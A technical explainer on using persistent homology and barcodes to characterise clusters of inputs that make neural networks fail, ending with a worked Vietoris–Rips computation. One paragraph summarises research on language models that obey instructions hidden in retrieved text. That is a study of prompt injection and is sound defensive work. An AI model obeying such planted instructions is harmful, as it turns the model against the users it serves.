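# Using persistent homology to characterise clusters of failure-inducing inputs for neural networks

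## What failure clusters are and what persistent homology measures

Persistent homology is a method from computational topology for describing the shape of a set of points. It records how clusters, loops and enclosed voids among the points appear and vanish as the scale of observation grows. Researchers have applied it in fields from biomedicine to finance and, more recently, to neural networks, but its use on the inputs that a network gets wrong is much less developed. Analysing these inputs as a set of points may show how many distinct kinds of failure there are, how well separated the kinds are and what shape they have.

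Suppose an image classifier makes a thousand errors on its test set, and its developer wants to know whether they have one cause or twenty. The error count is consistent with either. A single cause, such as a shortage of night-time photographs in the training data, may have a single fix. If there are twenty causes, the developer may fix the most common one, see the error count halve, and stop with nineteen faults still in place.

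### From a list of errors to their causes

A *failure-inducing input* is an input on which the network's output breaks a stated criterion. A classifier's output usually has to match the true label, while a chatbot's might have to follow a rule against unsafe answers. To compare such inputs, a tester usually turns each one into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers computed by the network under study or by another model. Inputs that are similar in ways the model has learned to represent tend to get vectors that lie close together. A *failure cluster* is a group of failure-inducing inputs that lie close together in the chosen representation.

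A *failure mode* is a set of failures that share a cause. Software testers call the cause a fault, and a single wrong line of code can make hundreds of tests fail. A neural network has no wrong line to find, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, estimated the number of faults by clustering mispredicted images. They extracted features of each image with a separate image-recognition network, added the true and predicted labels, reduced the number of dimensions and ran an algorithm that finds dense groups. One small network for handwritten digits mispredicted 9,270 images, all but a few dozen of which fell into 85 clusters. A network for colour photographs mispredicted only 2,880, but these fell into 187 clusters. The exact counts depend on settings that the researchers tuned, but networks with more errors did not generally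 have more clusters. Of the six networks in the study, the three with the most errors had the three lowest cluster counts.

In *CAFD*, which presents a method for choosing which test images to label, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) call it "highly misleading" to compare such methods by failure counts, because many inputs fail for the same reasons. Simulated driving tests have the same problem. The search procedure in *Dynasto* (2026) finds many failures that are minor variations of one pattern of behaviour, so *Dynasto* filters out near-duplicates and groups similar failures into modes.

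Where testers know the failure scenarios beforehand, they can directly compare the number of failures with the number of scenarios. Attaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, list 4,937 failure-inducing images for one network, which nine known scenarios account for. For two other networks, 865 images fall into six scenarios and 283 into two. For all three networks, the scenario counts add up to more than the number of images (5,561 for the first network), so some images must belong to more than one scenario. A method that assigns each image to only one group cannot represent an image that fails for two reasons.

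A failure cluster is evidence for a failure mode but doesn't prove that one exists. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the link by adding 85% of a cluster to the training data, retraining the network, and testing it on the remaining 15%. They repeated this for each of the ten largest clusters. One of their networks, ResNet20, had misclassified every image in the clusters before retraining. Afterwards, it classified 69% of the held-out images correctly on average, compared with 29.8% of the images in the other clusters. Retraining on a cluster helped most with that cluster but also helped with others, so the clusters matched causes only loosely.

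Much of the literature uses "failure mode" in another sense, to mean a subset of the data on which the model does badly and in which a domain expert would recognise a distinct concept. Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, object that the second condition is subjective, because two doctors may reasonably interpret the same group of misclassified brain scans differently. Their definition of a failure pattern does not rely on concepts. They draw a graph in which edges join similar inputs, delete every input that the classifier got right, and define a failure pattern as a group of at least M remaining inputs that meets a chosen rule of connectedness. The user still decides what counts as similar and how large M should be.

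The *failure region* is the part of input or embedding space in which the network fails. The collected failures are only a sample of it, and sometimes a poor one. *Topological structure of complex predictions* (2022) describes seven confusing images from the class "cassette player" that point to a problem with the labels. Across 100 training runs of the same classifier, the model misclassified an average of only 1.3 of the seven, so a developer working from a list of errors would have seen just one or two of them. But in 74 of the runs, all seven were close together in a graph of the model's predictions, next to images from another class.

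### From points to barcodes

A set of embeddings with a distance between each pair is a *point cloud*. Its points are separate, so persistent homology builds a shape by joining them. For a chosen threshold ε, an edge joins any two points whose distance is at most ε. A filled triangle joins any three points that all have edges to one another, a filled tetrahedron joins any four that do, and so on for larger groups. Points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts are called *simplices*. A *simplicial complex* is a shape made of simplices fitted together along their faces, and the one this rule produces is the *Vietoris–Rips complex* at scale ε.

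*Homology* is the algebra that counts the holes in such a shape. Each dimension *k* has a homology group, H*k*, whose rank is the *k*-th *Betti number*, β*k*. β0 counts connected components, β1 counts independent loops that no triangles fill, and β2 counts enclosed voids, like the inside of a hollow ball.

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with 50 noisy points on two circles. Suppose a similar example in which one circle has radius 1 and 17 points, the other has radius 2 and 33 points, and the gap between them is 1. If the points are spread fairly evenly and the noise is small, the complex changes roughly as follows.

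| Threshold ε | Components (β0) | Loops (β1) | The complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | Separate points |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | Two closed rings |
| 1.4 | 1 | 2 | Two rings joined where they are nearest |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | Triangles cover the small ring's hole |
| 4.2 | 1 | 0 | Triangles cover both holes |

No single row is the right one. A developer would report two groups with ε fixed at 0.6 but only one with ε fixed at 1.4. Persistent homology avoids choosing a threshold by using all of them. As ε grows, edges and triangles are added but never removed, so each complex contains all the earlier ones, forming a nested sequence called a *filtration*.

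Betti numbers alone cannot show whether a feature has lasted from one threshold to the next. A complex with one loop at ε = 1 and one loop at ε = 2 might have kept the same loop, or lost one and gained another. Because the complexes are nested, we can follow a loop from the smaller complex into the larger one and check whether triangles have filled it. Formally, the persistent homology group for two thresholds is the image of the earlier H*k* in the later one, which represents the features of the first complex that still exist in the second.

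Each feature thus has a *birth* b, the threshold at which it appears, and a *death* d, the threshold at which it merges into an older feature or fills in. Its *persistence* is d − b. A *barcode* shows each feature as a horizontal bar from b to d, with the bars grouped by dimension. In the example, H0 has 50 bars, all starting at 0. Forty-eight end by about 0.5 as neighbouring points join up, one ends near 1 when the two rings meet, and one never ends. H1 has two long bars, from about 0.5 to 1.8 for the small circle and from about 0.5 to 3.5 for the large one, and perhaps a few very short ones from the noise. A *persistence diagram* plots each feature as the point (b, d). The circles appear at about (0.5, 1.8) and (0.5, 3.5), well above the diagonal, while short-lived features lie close to it. A computer finds the births and deaths by reducing a large matrix.

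Short bars can carry information, although analysts by convention usually read long bars as structure and short ones as noise. The lengths of the 48 short bars in H0 show how densely the points lie along the circles, even though these bars do not mark separate clusters.

Herbert Edelsbrunner, David Letscher and Afra Zomorodian introduced persistent homology in 2002. One earlier method, size functions, was used by computer vision researchers to compare shapes in the early 1990s and gives the same information as persistent homology in dimension 0. In 2005 Zomorodian and Gunnar Carlsson gave the computation a more general algebraic basis.

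### What a barcode keeps and what it loses

Topology concerns the relative position of points (Datta, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*), not their coordinates. Moving, turning, bending or stretching a complex does not change its Betti numbers, as long as nothing tears and no separate parts fuse. A ring one unit across and a ring a thousand units across both have one component and one loop.

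Their barcodes nevertheless differ, because a Vietoris–Rips barcode plots births and deaths on a distance scale. Doubling every distance in a point cloud doubles every birth and death. In the example, the larger circle has twice the radius of the smaller one, so its bar ends at about twice the threshold. The end of the second-longest H0 bar gives the gap between the circles. Although barcodes are called "topological", they also measure distances, and these are often the useful part for failure clusters. Whether two groups are well separated depends mostly on how far apart they lie compared with the spacing inside each.

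The H0 barcode does not show how the clusters are arranged. Three tight clusters at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 5 merge at the same thresholds as three in a straight line with gaps of 5, so the long H0 bars are identical. The barcode also does not record how many points each cluster contains, which points they are, or where the clusters lie in the embedding. A classifier that fails on snow and one that fails on handwriting could produce the same barcode. Finding out what the clusters have in common requires going back to the inputs in them.

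Distance is also only one way to order a complex. *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology* (2018) builds the filtration by sweeping through the values of a classifier's output function, so persistence measures how robust the features of the decision boundary are. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) orders a complex of tasks by how reliably a model performs them, so a long bar marks a feature that survives over a wide range of reliability levels rather than distances between inputs. *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) makes the general point that persistence is always relative to a filtration. The analyst chooses a filtration instead of a single threshold, and others can at least see and dispute that choice. For failures, it includes the choice of embedding and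 distance, and a different embedding can split one cluster or merge two.

### How much work deals with failures directly

One line of research, which includes work by Aghababaeyan and colleagues and Attaoui and colleagues, clusters mispredicted inputs. These studies produce lists of clusters but no barcodes. Another line uses Mapper, an algorithm that divides data into overlapping slices, clusters each slice and links clusters that share points to form a graph. *Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018) uses Mapper to organise clean and noisy images of digits by prediction error, and extracts between 37 and 41 groups of failures in each of five runs. Mapper is a method from topological data analysis, but the study does not compute persistent homology.

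The third strand, by far the largest, computes barcodes from what happens inside a network. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) divides the field into work on network structure, input and output spaces, internal representations, and training. None of its section headings refers to sets of failures; the closest section is a short one on detecting adversarial, out-of-distribution and shifted examples.

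Searches of arXiv in December 2026, under several different wordings, turned up no study that computes a barcode on a set of inputs chosen because a network failed on them. Work published only elsewhere may exist. What the searches did turn up differs from a failure set in the choice of points:

- Some studies use all the inputs, right and wrong together. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) finds that a model for tabular data errs more, and is more often overconfident, on test sets whose embeddings break into more pieces. *HOLE* (2025) offers a visual tool for spotting mixed classes and outliers in embeddings.
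- Others look inside the processing of an input. The points in *TIPS* (2026) are the tokens, or word fragments, of one question to a language model, and *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) works with graphs of a network's activations.
- *Mixup Barcodes* (2024) measures how two point clouds interact, for instance two classes that a network has failed to pull apart. It could in principle take failures as one cloud and successes as the other.

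Two studies come closer. In one, Fay and colleagues compute barcodes on the activations of attacked prompts alone, meaning prompts with an instruction hidden in a retrieved text. They selected prompts that contained an attack, whether or not it succeeded, so the cloud mixes cases in which the model obeyed the hidden instruction with cases in which it refused or ignored it. Only obeying is a failure. An appendix separates the three outcomes when measuring how widely activations spread in different directions, but the main barcode analysis compares only clean prompts with attacked ones.

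Datta and colleagues compute H0 and H1 for images from outside a classifier's training distribution, which they selected by source dataset. In one experiment, a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 receives images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Strictly speaking, every one of these images is a failure, since the network has no correct label to give. But the experiment's design gives all these failures the same cause, so they are a poor model of a developer's thousand ordinary errors of unknown origin.

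For ordinary errors, the closest method to persistent homology is Nguyen and Nguyen's graph of misclassified inputs. If groups are defined by connectedness alone, they are the connected components that H0 counts at a single scale. Varying the similarity threshold and recording the values at which groups merge would produce a barcode.

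## Collecting failures and representing them as points

A Vietoris–Rips barcode depends only on the distances between points. Before computing one, a tester has to decide what counts as a failure, where to look for failures, how to turn each failure into a vector and how to measure distance, and each of these decisions can add or remove clusters.

### The failure criterion

A binary criterion sorts inputs into failures and successes. For classifiers, *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) defines E(x) = 0 if the predicted label h(x) equals the true label y, and E(x) = 1 otherwise. A graded criterion also measures how bad an error is, usually by the *loss*, which Ballester and colleagues describe as the degree of inaccuracy of a prediction.

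A common loss for classifiers is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. An image with p = 0.45 has a loss of 0.80, and one with p = 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. Both may be errors, but the first is a near miss that another training run might get right. A correct answer can also have a higher loss than an error. If a network gives the true class 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, its answer is correct with a loss of 1.20. A network that gives the true class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55 makes an error with a loss of only 0.80. When a network estimates a quantity such as an angle, there are no labels to match, so the tester has to choose an error threshold, and moving it changes which points are in the cloud.

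Mistakes in the labels lead to mistakes under both kinds of criterion. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) corrupted some of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the result. After 50 passes through the data, the network gave the original, correct label for 71–79% of the corrupted images and the corrupted label for only 7–11%. A tester who trusted the corrupted labels would count about nine in ten of these images as failures, although the network was right about most of them.

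### Where the inputs come from

In held-out data, each failure mode appears about as often as it does in the source of the data, so rare modes supply few points. But in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, the best method covered 90% of the failure scenarios even when their images made up 5–10% of the total, and its clusters were more than 70% pure. Some testers, including Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, enlarge the sample by adding errors from the training set. Training has already corrected many of the errors there, however, so the remaining ones may over-represent odd or mislabelled images.

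Corrupted data produces more failures, but the tester's choice of corruptions determines the proportion of each type. If the tester adds fog, blur and noise to the same photographs, the failures may form three clusters simply because there were three corruptions.

Search-generated tests carry a greater risk, because many generators start from a few *seed* inputs and perturb them repeatedly. Suppose a search starts from 20 images of 3,072 pixel values each and makes 50 failing copies of each by adding random noise with standard deviation 0.02 to every value. Two copies of the same image then lie about 0.02 × √(2 × 3,072) ≈ 1.6 apart. If the seeds are at least 10 apart, the H0 barcode has 980 bars that end near 1.6, 19 that end at about 10 or later, and one that never ends. An analyst would report 20 failure clusters even if all 1,000 inputs failed for the same reason.

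The generator affects correctly classified inputs in the same way, so a tester can use them as a check. If the perturbed copies that the network classified correctly also form 20 clusters, the clusters come from the seeds. A tester can avoid the problem by using many seeds and keeping one failure from each, or can at least record which seed each failure came from.

### Duplicates and the comparison set

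Ordinary datasets contain repeated images too. Exact duplicates are at distance 0 and add only bars of length zero, but they inflate the apparent size of a cluster and can mislead methods based on nearest neighbours. If there are 16 copies of an image, the 15 nearest neighbours of each copy are the other copies, so the group may have no links to the rest of the data.

To remove near-duplicates, a tester can go through the failures in random order and keep a point only if it is more than some distance r from every point already kept. Every finite H0 bar is then longer than r. The lengths of the shortest bars therefore depend partly on r, and any set compared with the failures needs to be thinned in the same way, with the same r.

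The *comparison set* consists of successful inputs matched to the failures in number, class and source. Number matters because larger samples have more topological features. Świder (2024), in *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, computed barcodes from 50 to 500 images of each CIFAR-100 class. In the last layers of two networks, the number of loops and voids rose steeply with the number of images. Świder advises great care when comparing sets of different sizes, even if they come from the same distribution.

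Failures and successes can differ in their mix of classes because errors concentrate in hard classes. If most failures are cats and dogs, successes drawn evenly from ten classes will probably form more clusters simply because they include more classes. Sun and colleagues compared 300 images with corrupted labels and 300 with clean ones, without matching the groups by class. The total length of the H1 bars was about 1.3 to 1.4 times as great for the corrupted group. When they compared each group with random point clouds that had the same mean and spread for each class, they could no longer detect a difference between the groups. The way the classes are arranged may therefore explain the original result.

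Matching by source means taking successes from the same cameras, corruptions or seeds as the failures. Without it, differences between the two groups may only reflect where the data came from.

### Raw inputs, outside features and hidden activations

In raw pixel space, two photographs are close if they have similar colours in the same positions. Moving an object a few pixels can put a photograph far from its original, while photographs of two different animals on the same snowy background may lie close together. Pixel clusters therefore often reflect framing and lighting. Text has no such natural coordinates until a model turns it into numbers.

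Features from an outside model, such as the VGG-16 network used in the fault-clustering work described earlier, reflect the similarities that model has learned. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) gives examples from a network that classifies head poses. In one cluster of failures, a hidden eye seemed to cause the errors. In two others, the head was close to the borderline between poses, a case missing from the training data. But an outside model's features can leave out differences that matter for the task. A model trained on everyday photographs, for example, may represent two kinds of tumour almost identically.

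*Hidden activations* are the values that the network under study computes between its input and its output. Two inputs are close at a given layer if the network has processed them similarly up to that point. In image networks, early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, and later ones to features useful for the task. Świder found that training an existing network further on new data changed the topology of the middle and final layers more than that of the early ones. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its feature detectors. Keeping the whole grid preserves where a feature appeared in the image, which averaging over the grid would discard.

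A language model computes a vector for each token at every layer. Testers often keep only the vector for the last token, as some studies of adversarial prompts do. In the usual design, only this position can draw on the whole prompt, and the model uses its final-layer vector to predict the next token. Two prompts are therefore close if they put the model in a similar state for predicting what follows. But the vector also depends on the last token itself. If half of the prompts end in a question mark and half in a full stop, the point cloud may split by punctuation, so ending every prompt with the same tokens is safer.

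A further weakness of using the failing network's own activations is that the network may be failing because it does not represent some difference between inputs. Suppose a driving network misses pedestrians at night and pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars. A person would see two problems, but if a late layer gives both groups nearly the same vectors as empty road, they form one cluster. If two inputs have identical activations at some layer, no distance computed at that layer, or at a later layer that depends only on it, can separate them. In the last layers of a classifier, failures may gather around the class that the network wrongly chose, in which case the clusters add little to a confusion matrix. Activations are better evidence of how the network groups its failures, while features from outside the network are better evidence of how many kinds of input are involved, so disagreements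 between the two are also informative.

### Ways to measure distance

| Distance | Formula | Two points are close if |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²) | all their coordinates are similar |
| Cosine | 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) | they point in similar directions, whatever their lengths |
| Mahalanobis | √((x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)) | they differ little relative to the spread of the data in each direction |
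| Shortest path on a nearest-neighbour graph | Smallest sum of edge lengths over all paths from x to y | a short chain of neighbours links them |

In the Mahalanobis formula, S is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the data vary in each direction. The graph in the last row joins each point to its k nearest neighbours.

For vectors scaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both rank pairs of points in the same order and produce the same topological features, but at different thresholds. Without that scaling, the two distances can give different results. For example, multiplying all activations by 3 triples the length of every bar in the Euclidean barcode but leaves the cosine barcode unchanged.

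The choice of distance and scaling can reverse a conclusion. Sun and colleagues asked when, during training, the total length of H1 bars becomes greater for networks trained on noisy labels than for those trained on clean ones. For a simple network on handwritten digits, this happened after 30 passes through the data with Euclidean or cosine distance, but they found no lasting crossover after rescaling each activation to a common spread. For a network on CIFAR-10, every version showed a crossover, after 30 passes with raw distances and after 20 with the others.

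Mahalanobis distance can be uninformative when there are fewer failures than dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions has no inverse, because the points vary in at most 999 directions. Software may substitute a *pseudoinverse*, which ignores the remaining directions. If the points vary in all 999, rescaling these directions to equal spread puts every pair of points at exactly the same distance, √(2 × 999) ≈ 44.7, so no clusters can be detected. A tester can avoid this by estimating the covariance matrix from a much larger set of inputs or by first reducing the number of dimensions.

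### Why many dimensions hide structure

Even without that mistake, distances become more alike, relative to their average, as dimensions are added. If two points have coordinates drawn independently from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), each coordinate of their difference has variance 2, so their squared distance in d dimensions averages 2d. The distance itself averages 1.77 with a standard deviation of 0.93 in two dimensions, and about 90.5 with a standard deviation of about 1 in 4,096 dimensions, a common vector size for mid-sized language models.

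Suppose two clusters of such points in 4,096 dimensions have centres 10 units apart. Along the line between the centres, the gap is ten times the spread within each cluster and would be obvious in a one-dimensional plot. But the squared distance between points in different clusters averages 8,192 + 100, which corresponds to a distance of about 91.1. This is only 0.6 more than the typical distance within a cluster, a difference well within the random variation. With 500 points in each cluster, the two clusters join at about the same threshold as the points within each one, so the gap produces no distinct H0 bar.

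Real activations are usually less extreme, since their coordinates are correlated and the data vary mainly in a smaller number of directions, but the problem can still be severe. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, applied a density-based clustering algorithm to the raw activations of a network that decodes radio signals. The algorithm left every sample unclustered, which they attribute to high dimensionality. A theoretical paper, *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024), finds that persistence diagrams also stop being reliable descriptions of small samples with high-dimensional noise. A histogram of pairwise distances quickly shows how bad the problem is in a given dataset.

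### Recovering a noisy circle

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, tested which distances still work under such noise. They sampled 1,000 points from each of five shapes (a circle, two linked circles, a circle pinched almost into a figure eight, a sphere and a torus), placed them in up to 50 dimensions, and added Gaussian noise to every coordinate. They computed barcodes with Euclidean distance and twelve alternatives, using three random seeds.

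For a shape with m true holes, their score is (pₘ − pₘ₊₁)/pₘ, where pₘ is the persistence of the m-th most persistent feature. It is close to 1 when the true holes stand out and close to 0 when they do not. The score is also 0 if every feature dies before reaching 1.25 times its birth threshold.

For a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, the Euclidean score fell to zero when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.2 per coordinate. At a standard deviation of 0.25, noise alone puts two points about 0.25 × √100 = 2.5 apart, which is more than the circle's diameter of 2. At this noise level, Euclidean distance revealed no persistent loop in about 30 or more dimensions.

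Shortest paths on the nearest-neighbour graph helped only a little, probably because a single stray edge across the circle creates a shortcut. The best results came from distances based on random walks, which use many paths at once:

- *Effective resistance* starts from R = (Hᵢⱼ + Hⱼᵢ)/V, where Hᵢⱼ is the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from point i to point j, and V is the sum of all the points' edge counts. In large graphs, R depends almost entirely on how many edges i and j have. The corrected version is therefore R − 1/dᵢ − 1/dⱼ + 2aᵢⱼ/(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of edges at i, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins i and j and 0 otherwise.
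- *Diffusion distance* compares where two walks are likely to be after t steps. It equals √(V Σₖ (Pᵢₖ − Pⱼₖ)²/dₖ), where Pᵢₖ is the probability that a walk from i is at k after t steps.

Effective resistance and diffusion distance both detected the circle almost perfectly up to a noise level of about 0.3. They did less well on the torus, where effective resistance only matched Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did worse, although denser sampling helped. On six sets of gene-activity measurements from single cells, where biologists already knew of one or two cycles, these two random-walk methods scored higher than the other distances. The comparison used the best settings for each method, but this probably did not favour these two, because only two settings were tried for effective resistance and four for diffusion distance, compared with 24 for one competitor.

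The benchmark covers loops and voids but not H0, so it does not show that these distances give the correct number of clusters. The distance between two well-separated groups may also be infinite, because the nearest-neighbour graph may contain no path between them. Damrich and colleagues replaced infinite distances with twice the largest finite one. In an H0 barcode, the length of the bar for the two groups would then reflect that convention rather than the size of the gap, and changing k could connect the groups.

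### How dimension reduction changes clusters

Many failure-clustering studies reduce the number of dimensions before clustering. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) projects the points onto the few directions in which they vary most. This projection never increases the distance between two points, so points connected through a chain of neighbours at a given distance threshold stay connected. Plain PCA can therefore merge clusters at that threshold but cannot split them.

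PCA can also reveal a gap by discarding noise. In the example with two clusters of 500 points, the variance along the line between the centres is 26, of which the gap contributes 25. In a sample of this size, noise alone produces a variance of at most about 9 in any direction, so the first component captures the gap. But if one cluster has only 10 of the 1,000 points, the variance along that line is about 2. The leading components then miss the gap, and PCA removes a rare failure mode before the barcode is computed. Damrich and colleagues found that keeping too many components retained noise and keeping too few lost the shape, and the right number is rarely known in advance.

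*t-SNE* is a method for drawing high-dimensional data, usually in two dimensions. It gives each neighbour j of a point i a weight proportional to exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²), where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them and σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood. It then arranges the points so that weights computed in a similar way from their new positions match the original ones. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies all of a point's weights by the same factor, which cancels when t-SNE scales them to sum to 1. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this to prove that strongly separated and barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same plot.

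The same property helps t-SNE cope with noise. High-dimensional noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, about 8,192 in the example above, and this shared amount doesn't affect t-SNE's output. Both t-SNE and *UMAP*, a related method that also starts from nearest neighbours, show the loop in the noisy circle. However, the size of a gap on the page is a poor guide to the size of the gap in the data.

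t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE displayed as two groups. Adding one point at the overall mean destroyed the separation, because that point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. t-SNE also tends to pull outliers into the main body of the data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, it mixed 50 fraudulent users with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. Isolated failures could be lost in the same way.

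Splitting is an equally serious problem for failure sets. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) show that t-SNE and UMAP can separate overlapping groups and break unclustered data into small islands, especially when the neighbourhood setting is low. When they applied t-SNE to a network's features for CIFAR-10 images, it placed some images of ambiguous class, which classifiers often get wrong, inside well-separated clusters.

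Tuononen and colleagues found that applying UMAP before clustering generally increased both the number of clusters and the number of unclustered samples, and that the results varied erratically across layers and settings. They kept UMAP only for plots. When they clustered without it, using settings that left few samples unclustered, nearly all the radio network's activations fell into one large group. In the plots, these activations varied continuously with signal quality. Failures may also vary continuously, for example as an image gets gradually darker, and any cluster count would then depend on where the analyst chose to divide them.

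## Computing a barcode

The computation starts from a distance matrix, which lists the tester's chosen distance between every pair of failures. Six points in the plane make an example small enough to work through by hand: A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (1, 1), D (0, 1), E (5, 0) and F (5.5, 0). The first four are the corners of a square, and E and F are a close pair some way to its right.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
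|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| B | | 1 | 1.414 | 4 | 4.5 |
| C | | | 1 | 4.123 | 4.610 |
| D | | | | 5.099 | 5.590 |
| E | | | | | 0.5 |

### Building and ordering the filtration

A simplex enters the Vietoris–Rips filtration at its *diameter*, the largest distance between any two of its vertices. Triangle ABC has sides of 1, 1 and 1.414, so it enters at 1.414. Six points give 15 edges and 20 triangles. Computing H1 requires simplices only up to triangles, and computing H2 requires them only up to tetrahedra.

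Conventions for the threshold differ. Otter, Porter and colleagues (2015), in *A Roadmap for the Computation of Persistent Homology*, join two points when their distance is at most 2ε rather than ε, which halves every birth and death value. Barcodes from two programs can be compared directly only if both programs use the same convention.

Several simplices often enter at the same threshold, but the algorithm has to process them one at a time. *Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) orders them by diameter, then by dimension, then by a fixed order of their vertices. Any other tie-breaking rule that puts every simplex after its faces gives the same barcode, though it can change which simplices the algorithm pairs. With ties in both diameter and dimension broken alphabetically, the example's list starts with the six points and continues EF, AB, AD, BC, CD, AC, BD, ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD.

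Each new simplex either creates a feature of its own dimension or destroys a feature one dimension lower. A new edge closes a loop or joins two components, and a new triangle completes the surface of a void or fills a loop. Computing a barcode means working out which happens at each step and matching each simplex that destroys a feature with the one that created it.

### Finding components with union-find

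H0 can be computed with a *union-find* structure instead of a matrix. The structure gives each component one representative point and quickly looks up the representative of any point. The program goes through the edges from shortest to longest. If the two ends of an edge have different representatives, the program merges their components and records a death at the edge's length. If they have the same representative, the edge closes a loop and leaves the components unchanged.

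| Edge | Length | Effect | Components afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF | 0.5 | Merger | {A} {B} {C} {D} {E, F} |
| AB | 1 | Merger | {A, B} {C} {D} {E, F} |
| AD | 1 | Merger | {A, B, D} {C} {E, F} |
| BC | 1 | Merger | {A, B, C, D} {E, F} |
| CD | 1 | Loop | {A, B, C, D} {E, F} |
| AC, BD | 1.414 | Loops | {A, B, C, D} {E, F} |
| BE | 4 | Merger | {A, B, C, D, E, F} |

The finite H0 bars end at 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 4, and the sixth bar never ends. The pass can stop at BE, since five mergers are enough to connect six points. The five merging edges form a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the points. The procedure that finds it is Kruskal's algorithm.

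### Finding loops by matrix reduction

The pass over the edges shows that CD closes a loop at threshold 1, but it does not show when triangles fill that loop. The program uses a *boundary matrix* to find this. The part needed for H1 has a column for each triangle and a row for each edge, both in filtration order, with a 1 wherever the edge is a side of the triangle. Arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. If two triangles share an edge, adding their columns cancels that edge and leaves the outline of the combined shape.

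Here are the columns for the square's four triangles, followed by the two that change during reduction.

| | ABC | ABD | ACD | BCD | ACD reduced | BCD reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AD | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AC | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BD | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest 1 in a column is its *pivot*, which marks the side that entered last. The program works from left to right. Whenever a column has the same pivot as an earlier one, the program adds the earlier column to it, and repeats this until the pivot is new or the column is all zeros:

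1. ABC has pivot AC and ABD has pivot BD. Both pivots are new, so the columns stay as they are.
2. ACD also has pivot AC. Adding column ABC leaves AB, AD, BC and CD, the four sides of the square. The pivot is now CD, which is new.
3. BCD has pivot BD. Adding column ABD leaves the same four sides, with pivot CD. Adding the reduced ACD column leaves zeros.

Each pivot pairs an edge that creates a loop with the triangle in that column, which destroys it. CD entered at 1 and ACD at 1.414, so the example has an H1 bar from 1 to about 1.414. The pairs AC–ABC and BD–ABD both begin and end at 1.414. They exist only because the algorithm adds simplices one at a time, and programs leave them out of the barcode. The column for BCD is zero because this triangle completes the hollow surface of a tetrahedron rather than destroying a loop. The solid tetrahedron ABCD fills that surface at the same threshold.

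The other 16 triangles all include E or F and add no bars of positive length. For instance, edge CE closes a loop at 4.123, but triangle BCE fills it at the same threshold. Reducing the edge columns, whose rows are points, gives the same H0 bars as union-find.

### What the computation costs

The number of triangles grows with the cube of the number of points. A set of 1,000 failures has 499,500 edges and 166,167,000 triangles, and computing H2 would also require about 41 billion tetrahedra. The reduction's worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of simplices. *Worst-Case Examples for the Computation of Persistent Homology* (2026) proves that Vietoris–Rips filtrations of actual point sets can reach this bound. The reduction is much faster on typical data, because most columns contain few 1s and need few additions.

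Ripser, a widely used program for Vietoris–Rips barcodes, avoids most of the computation. Bauer gives an example with 192 points and homology up to H2. The standard method reduces 56,050,096 columns, one for every edge, triangle and tetrahedron. Ripser computes *cohomology*, which gives the same barcode from the transposed matrix with its order reversed. Each triangle then has a column listing the tetrahedra that contain it, and the tetrahedra, by far the most numerous simplices, need no columns. This leaves 1,179,808 columns. A second technique, *clearing*, skips columns that earlier steps have shown will reduce to zero, which lowers the count to 1,161,472. Clearing removes few columns at this stage, but they take a lot of computation to reduce, and Bauer reports that cohomology is much faster only when combined with clearing.

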